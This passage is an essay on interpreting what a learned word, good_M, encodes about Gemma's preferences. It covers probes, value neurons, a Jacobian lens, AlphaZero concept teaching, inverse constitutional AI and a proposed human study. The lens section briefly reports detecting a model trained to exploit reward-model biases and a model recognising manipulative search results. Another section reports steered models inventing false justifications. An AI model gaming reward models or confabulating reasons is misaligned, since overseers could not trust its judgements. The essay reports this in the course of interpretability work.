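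The usual first step is to train a probe to predict the model's judgements from its hidden states. However, a probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use when it judges. Suppose a model rates answers by how completely they cover the question, and complete answers are usually long. Its hidden states also encode length, because they encode position in the text. A probe could predict the ratings well from length alone, even though changing this encoded length would not change the ratings.

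*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) compares a reward model's hidden states with the average states for preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It concludes that, for some answers, the reward model may not rely on any of these preferences, and that the mechanism behind its scores remains uncertain. A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect, which may not include the model's actual criteria.

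To test whether something in the hidden states causes a judgement, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the judgement changes. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the numbers in hidden states, which they call neurons, that predict whether a model will answer a problem correctly. Their probes could predict this from fewer than 1% of the neurons, even before the model began its answer, although accuracy at that point was moderate.

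They then set the most predictive 1% of neurons, which they call value neurons, to zero in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, testing four layers separately. Without the intervention, the model solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems.

| Neurons set to zero | Problems solved (average over four layers) |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that predict the next token | 76.4% |
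| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons picked by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

Zeroing the value neurons in one layer also reduced scores on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on recall of facts. The comparison with four other sets of neurons makes this better evidence than a probe alone. Xu and colleagues still call it preliminary, noting that a probe trained on different answers might pick different neurons, and that value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large. Zeroing any neurons the model needs for solving problems would also produce the same pattern, whether or not they represent an estimate of success. Finally, the study concerns whether answers are correct, and a model's ratings can depend on much else.

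Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied something closer to ratings. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdicts. Pushing the hidden states along it changed the model's ratings of the statements and its judgements of whether news headlines were positive or negative.

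The same direction also tracked truth, with a correlation of 0.995 to a direction for true and false statements about the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the model away from the correct answer, it often produced made-up reasons for the wrong one. One output justified putting "ice" before "house" by stating that "i" comes before "h".

So the direction does affect judgements, but it seems to represent approval in general, whether of a policy, a word or a fact. If good_M moved Gemma's hidden states along such a direction, this would be some evidence of engagement. But it wouldn't show which criteria Gemma's approval depends on, because the model has presumably already applied them by the time it reaches a verdict. The invented reasons are also grounds for caution about the comments Gemma wrote before each rating, which could be justifications for a verdict already present in its hidden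 states.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) shows a useful way to separate the effects of hidden states from those of visible text. The researchers pushed seven open models towards internal states that the models describe as good or bad, which shifted the models' later choices. The shift persisted when every visible word was the same and only the stored record of earlier hidden states differed, and it grew with the strength of the push. The effect was nearly absent in a base model, which had been trained only to predict text, and appeared during DPO. If Gemma is similar, a researcher could test good_M by putting its embedding into Gemma's base version. If the word worked just as well there, it would probably not depend on the link between evaluation and choice.

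### A test of engagement

A researcher could combine these methods to test good_M directly:

1. Find a direction in Gemma's hidden states that predicts its choices between answers, and confirm that pushing along it changes those choices.
2. Measure how far good_M moves the hidden states along this direction, compared with the starting embedding.
3. Cancel that movement while leaving the rest of the hidden states alone, and compute the implied scores again.

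Suppose good_M agrees with Gemma on 128 of 200 pairs, as before, but on only 108 after the researcher cancels the movement. If cancelling an equally large movement along random directions leaves agreement at about 127, the word's success depends on the direction that also affects Gemma's choices. The controls should also include a direction fitted to shuffled choices, because such a direction produced most of the effect in Eftekharizadeh's experiment.

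If agreement didn't fall, the word might work through something unrelated to evaluation. But Gemma might also use different directions to write answers and to judge them, in which case the test would target the wrong directions. A fall in agreement would therefore be more informative than no fall.

### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to read some of a model's hidden states as words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the words the model produces then or later. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

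J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and h_final is the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position. Applying J_ℓ to a hidden state, followed by the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out the words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than those it is about to produce in one particular text.

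The lists often contain assessments that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticing a bug in code and recognising suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model trained to appeal to the biases of reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use deliberately.

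With the lens, a researcher could describe good_M without asking Gemma what the word means. They could read the lens's lists while Gemma processes a request for a good_M answer, and again while it judges finished answers. If "thorough" appeared both times, the researcher could suppress that representation and check whether the word's scores and Gemma's choices both changed. This would connect a readable criterion to both the word and the judgement, which plug-in evaluation can't do.

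Africa and Holmes used a simpler version of such a lens on their fine-tuned models. They found that the label for reckless sports advice also made Qwen and OLMo more likely to produce words that open a historical account, such as "originated". This was a by-product of the fine-tuning answers, which had also contained historical background. On Gemma, the lens showed only function words.

The Jacobian lens produces noisy lists in roughly the first third of the layers. Its basic form covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, though Gurnee and colleagues also describe an extension to longer phrases. The lens is most likely to miss a criterion that English has no word for, which is what good_M is supposed to capture. Good_M can't appear in the lists because Hewitt and colleagues prevented Gemma from producing it. Giving the word a trained output row, as Africa and Holmes did,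 might solve this. A researcher could then check whether good_M appears in the lists unprompted when Gemma reads an answer that it is about to rate highly.

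## Teaching the word to people

A learned word can pass every test on the model and still teach people nothing. Anyone can type good_M into a prompt and get an answer that Gemma rates highly, without knowing beforehand what kind of answer the word will produce. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

Someone who has learned Gemma's standard should be able to do three things:

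1. Predict which of two new answers Gemma will prefer.
2. Use the word to get what they want, even if they want only part of what it brings.
3. Tell where Gemma's standard departs from their own.

A person can have one of these abilities without having them all. Someone whose taste happens to resemble Gemma's will predict many of its choices without having learned anything, but will mispredict the pairs where Gemma's standard is unusual. Someone else might know that Gemma rates refusals lower, but not how to get a good_M answer that still corrects a mistaken question.

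Hewitt and colleagues add a condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best when the material is just beyond what they can do without help. A word for something far beyond that would mean nothing to them. The researchers who tried to teach people AlphaZero's chess concepts therefore chose some of the world's best players as students.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

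Schut and colleagues first released this study in 2023. The journal version is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each search produces a line of play that AlphaZero favours and others that it considers worse. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, the concept, that separates the two:

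minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every position t

Here z_t⁺ is the network's hidden state at step t of the favoured line, and z_t⁻ is its hidden state at the same step of a worse one. The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the favoured line as in the worse one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Setting every number in v to zero would satisfy the constraints as printed, so the actual computation presumably also requires some minimum difference between the two lines.

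This resembles the training of a learned word, with favoured and worse lines in place of chosen and rejected answers.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They searched two late layers of the network, where AlphaZero's games varied along more dimensions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other). This suggested that AlphaZero's games might contain ideas missing from human ones.

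Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions that satisfied the concept's constraints and used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. The student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

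The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it better, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, and together the filters left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

The novelty filter compares games, but not everything people know shows up in their games. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to play against the clock. The filter also can't show that every part of a concept is new, and the surviving concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

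### Before and after the lesson

Four grandmasters who had won world titles took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages, and never gave the players a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

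| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper prints +6 for the fourth grandmaster, but the counts give +9.)

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, provoking Black into a pawn move, and only then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

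Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But this spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the gain is fewer than three standard errors above zero. A cruder test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives even weaker evidence of an effect. If the lesson had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time.

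The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles with no lesson or with a lesson on something else. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was wrong may distrust the obvious move in the next dozen. The researchers reply that players at this level look for hidden ideas anyway. That is plausible, but it would have been better to test it by teaching two groups different AlphaZero concepts, then giving both groups puzzles on the first group's concept. Priming should help both groups, while learning the concept should help only the first.

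The comparison with random positions doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers made it only with the student program. So the study supports only the conclusion that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions. Schut and colleagues reasonably present it as a proof of concept for teaching by example, but it can't show how much the players learned about any particular concept.

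### Chess has a scoreboard

Grandmasters have good reason to copy AlphaZero's moves because it wins, although the study measured how often their moves matched AlphaZero's and not how many games they won.

Answer quality often has no such check. Some answers can be tested, as when code runs or fails, but an apology or a tiramisu recipe has no result as clear as a win or a loss. If Gemma prefers answers that accept a false premise, a person who adopts its standard will agree with Gemma more often and become a worse judge of answers. Teaching good_M should therefore aim to help people predict the model's judgments, without assuming that they will also learn to judge well. Knowing where Gemma's standard differs from good judgment matters more here than it did for the grandmasters.

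### Does a new concept need a new word?

Whatever the grandmasters learned, they learned it without new vocabulary. Schut and colleagues say they could avoid new language because chess champions can pick up a pattern from examples, but that communicating such concepts in other fields may require it.

Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for using new words. A word is shorter than the description it replaces. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one. A short word can also become part of a larger expression, such as "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also think that a label such as sentiment_M reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to see human concepts in a model. Finally, they argue that words stay in use when they are neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table,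 and a word that applied to everything would convey nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues also present the opposing view, which is that people often extend their knowledge by combining existing words into longer descriptions, without coining new ones. On this view, researchers need better methods for translating a model's concepts into ordinary language, and if nobody can describe a concept, nobody understands it. They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome.

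I think that concession settles less than either side might hope, because a name used for brevity can still have a written definition. "Doomscrolling" is a useful word, and it takes one sentence to explain. Someone with a good paragraph describing Gemma's standard could put it at the top of a prompt and call the standard good_M from then on. This might work less well on a small model than a trained embedding, but a person never sees the embedding and has to learn what good_M means from examples, a description or experience of using it.

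The ability to combine learned words is also a weaker reason to teach them to people than it seems, because ordinary descriptions can be combined too, and learned words can interfere with each other, as "~kidmode" and "~short" did.

Confirmation bias is a better reason to use the new word. A description of Gemma's standard has to use words such as "helpful" or "clear", and readers will give each word its human meaning. Examples make this less likely. But good_M still contains the English word "good", so researchers should test whether it makes people more careful.

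Chess research offers some support for the idea that existing words are inadequate. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description fits many chess plans and wouldn't have told the grandmaster where to put the bishop. They admit that their explanations may not capture the concept fully, and that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%.

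Neither result shows that description is impossible. The first description might need more work, and the deeper layers might combine human concepts in ways that take a paragraph to explain. In favor of description, Hewitt and colleagues found that long descriptions controlled Gemma nearly as well as learned words on average, but they tested the descriptions on Gemma rather than on people, and the concepts were ones that people had chosen.

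### Turning preferences into written principles

People who think a description is enough can use a more direct method that needs no learned word. In constitutional AI, developers give a model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and have it judge answers by those principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the process. They start from preference pairs and look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reconstruct the choices.

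A model reads each pair and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either votes for one answer or marks the principle irrelevant. The method keeps the principles with the largest margin of correct over incorrect votes, typically five.

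The table shows how often models reproduced the original choices, averaged over six runs. GPT-4o wrote the principles for all the human preferences, including the principles that GPT-3.5-Turbo applied.

| Preferences | Model making the choices | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented (cats, green, lemon) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Human | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Human, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
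| Human, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

The invented preferences were for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. A model can't guess these from general knowledge, so 87% is good evidence that the principles carried specific information. But Findeis and colleagues tested the principles on the same 30 pairs they had used to write them. For the human preferences, they used 65 pairs to write the principles and another 65 to test them.

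The principles made GPT-4o slightly less accurate on ordinary human preferences. Findeis and colleagues suggest that when it had a short list to follow, it stopped using some of what it had learned about what people like. A written description can therefore make judgments less accurate when the reader already has a good sense of the standard.

Learning the reversed preferences, in which the rejected answer became the chosen one, is more like learning an unfamiliar standard. With the principles, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27% to 66%. But reversing its unaided choices gives 72%, so it could have reached 66% without learning the individual criteria. It may have learned only that the worse answer should win. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few contrary principles may be enough to make a model adopt an opposite persona.

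The principles that worked for GPT-4o barely helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, so whether a description is sufficient evidently depends on the reader. All the readers in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how well a person would do with the same list.

When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead of testing them, GPT-4o's accuracy on the reversed preferences fell from 66% to 41%. Explanations that sounded reasonable for one pair often failed on others. The questionnaire about a learned word such as good_M produces a description without checking any of its parts against the model's choices, so it might benefit from testing them too.

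A list of principles can predict people's choices well without describing the criteria they used. Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists can fit the same choices equally well, and that their method doesn't show which principles the original judges used. In three of six runs on human preferences, the list included a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers. People presumably didn't set out to reward redundancy, and may have chosen longer answers for other merits.

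Applying the method to Gemma's choices would provide a strong competitor to good_M. The method can work with 65 pairs, only slightly more than the 50 at most used to train good_M, and its output is readable from the start. If people learned as much about Gemma from five tested principles as from the word, the extra work of training an embedding would be hard to justify.

### A study with people

The two sides disagree about something that a fairly simple experiment could measure. Participants would predict which of two answers Gemma prefers, after one of four kinds of preparation:

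- **Word with examples.** They see 12 preference pairs in which one answer is labelled as more good_M, then spend 15 minutes asking Gemma for good_M answers to questions of their own.
- **Written description.** They spend the same total time with a one-page description of Gemma's standard and no examples.
- **Examples alone.** They see the same 12 pairs without the word, and spend the 15 minutes reading further pairs.
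- **Nothing.** They learn only that they have to predict a language model's choices.

The researcher assigns people to the groups at random. The untaught group is essential because people won't start at 50%. They will use their own taste, which will agree with Gemma's on many pairs. A raw score can therefore be misleading. For example, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 73% of human choices before it had read any principles.

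The choice of test pairs can prevent participants from scoring well just by predicting their own preferences. The researcher first has a separate panel choose between the answers, then selects pairs so that Gemma agrees with the panel on half of them and disagrees on the other half. A participant with typical tastes who always predicts their own favourite will be right about half the time, and so will one who always predicts the opposite. To do better, participants have to know when Gemma differs from them. They should also say which answer they prefer, so that the researcher can score each person separately on the pairs where they and Gemma disagree.

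All the test pairs should use new instructions and answers, and Gemma's choice should be the same whichever answer comes first. The researcher should also settle the description in advance and give it a fair chance. Otherwise, if the description lost to the word, someone could object that a better description would have won. The best candidate might be a list of tested principles, edited by a good writer and tried out on a few readers.

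The word's main advantage over a fixed set of examples is that people can use it interactively. A person who suspects that good_M means "long" can ask for a short good_M answer and see what Gemma writes. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where a player could try a move and see AlphaZero's reply. But interaction may help whatever word the person types, so a fifth group should spend the same time asking Gemma for "good" answers. If this group did as well as the people using good_M, the benefit would have come from experimenting with Gemma and not from the learned word.

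The table shows how the main results would bear on the dispute.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The word with examples beats both the description and examples alone | A new word helps people learn the standard |
| The description does at least as well as the word with examples | Existing language is enough |
| The word with examples and examples alone do equally well, and both beat the description | Examples convey something the description misses, but the word adds nothing |
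| No taught group beats the untaught group | People learned nothing useful from these materials |

I'd guess the third result is the most likely, because it is closest to what happened in chess. It would be awkward for both sides, because the concept would have been hard to describe, as Hewitt and colleagues expect, but people would have learned it without a name.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose each person judges 40 pairs drawn from a big pool, average accuracy is about 60%, and people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. One person's score then has a standard deviation of

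√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40 + 0.06²) = 0.098

or about 10 points. With 60 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.098 × √(2/60), or 1.8 points. This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. To claim that the description does as well as the word, the researcher should state beforehand how large a deficit would matter, and show that the confidence interval excludes it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough.

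Prediction is only part of learning the concept. To test whether participants can also use the word, the researcher could give them a question with a false premise and ask them to write a prompt that produces an answer that corrects the premise and that Gemma rates highly. Typing only "good_M" may produce an answer that accepts the premise, so someone who understands the word will add an instruction to prevent this. People in the description group would write their prompts in ordinary English. Gemma's ratings and an independent check for the correction would show who succeeded.

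Brevity needs a different measure, because its benefits should appear only with repeated use. The researcher could record how long participants take to write each prompt, then bring them back a week later without their notes. Participants may do well with a one-page description while they can consult it but half forget it after a week, whereas a word might help them remember the examples. The researcher could test confirmation bias more easily, by showing two groups the same 12 pairs with the preferred answers labelled "good" for one group and "good_M" for the other. If the new label makes people more careful, the second group should do better on the pairs where Gemma's choice differs from their own.
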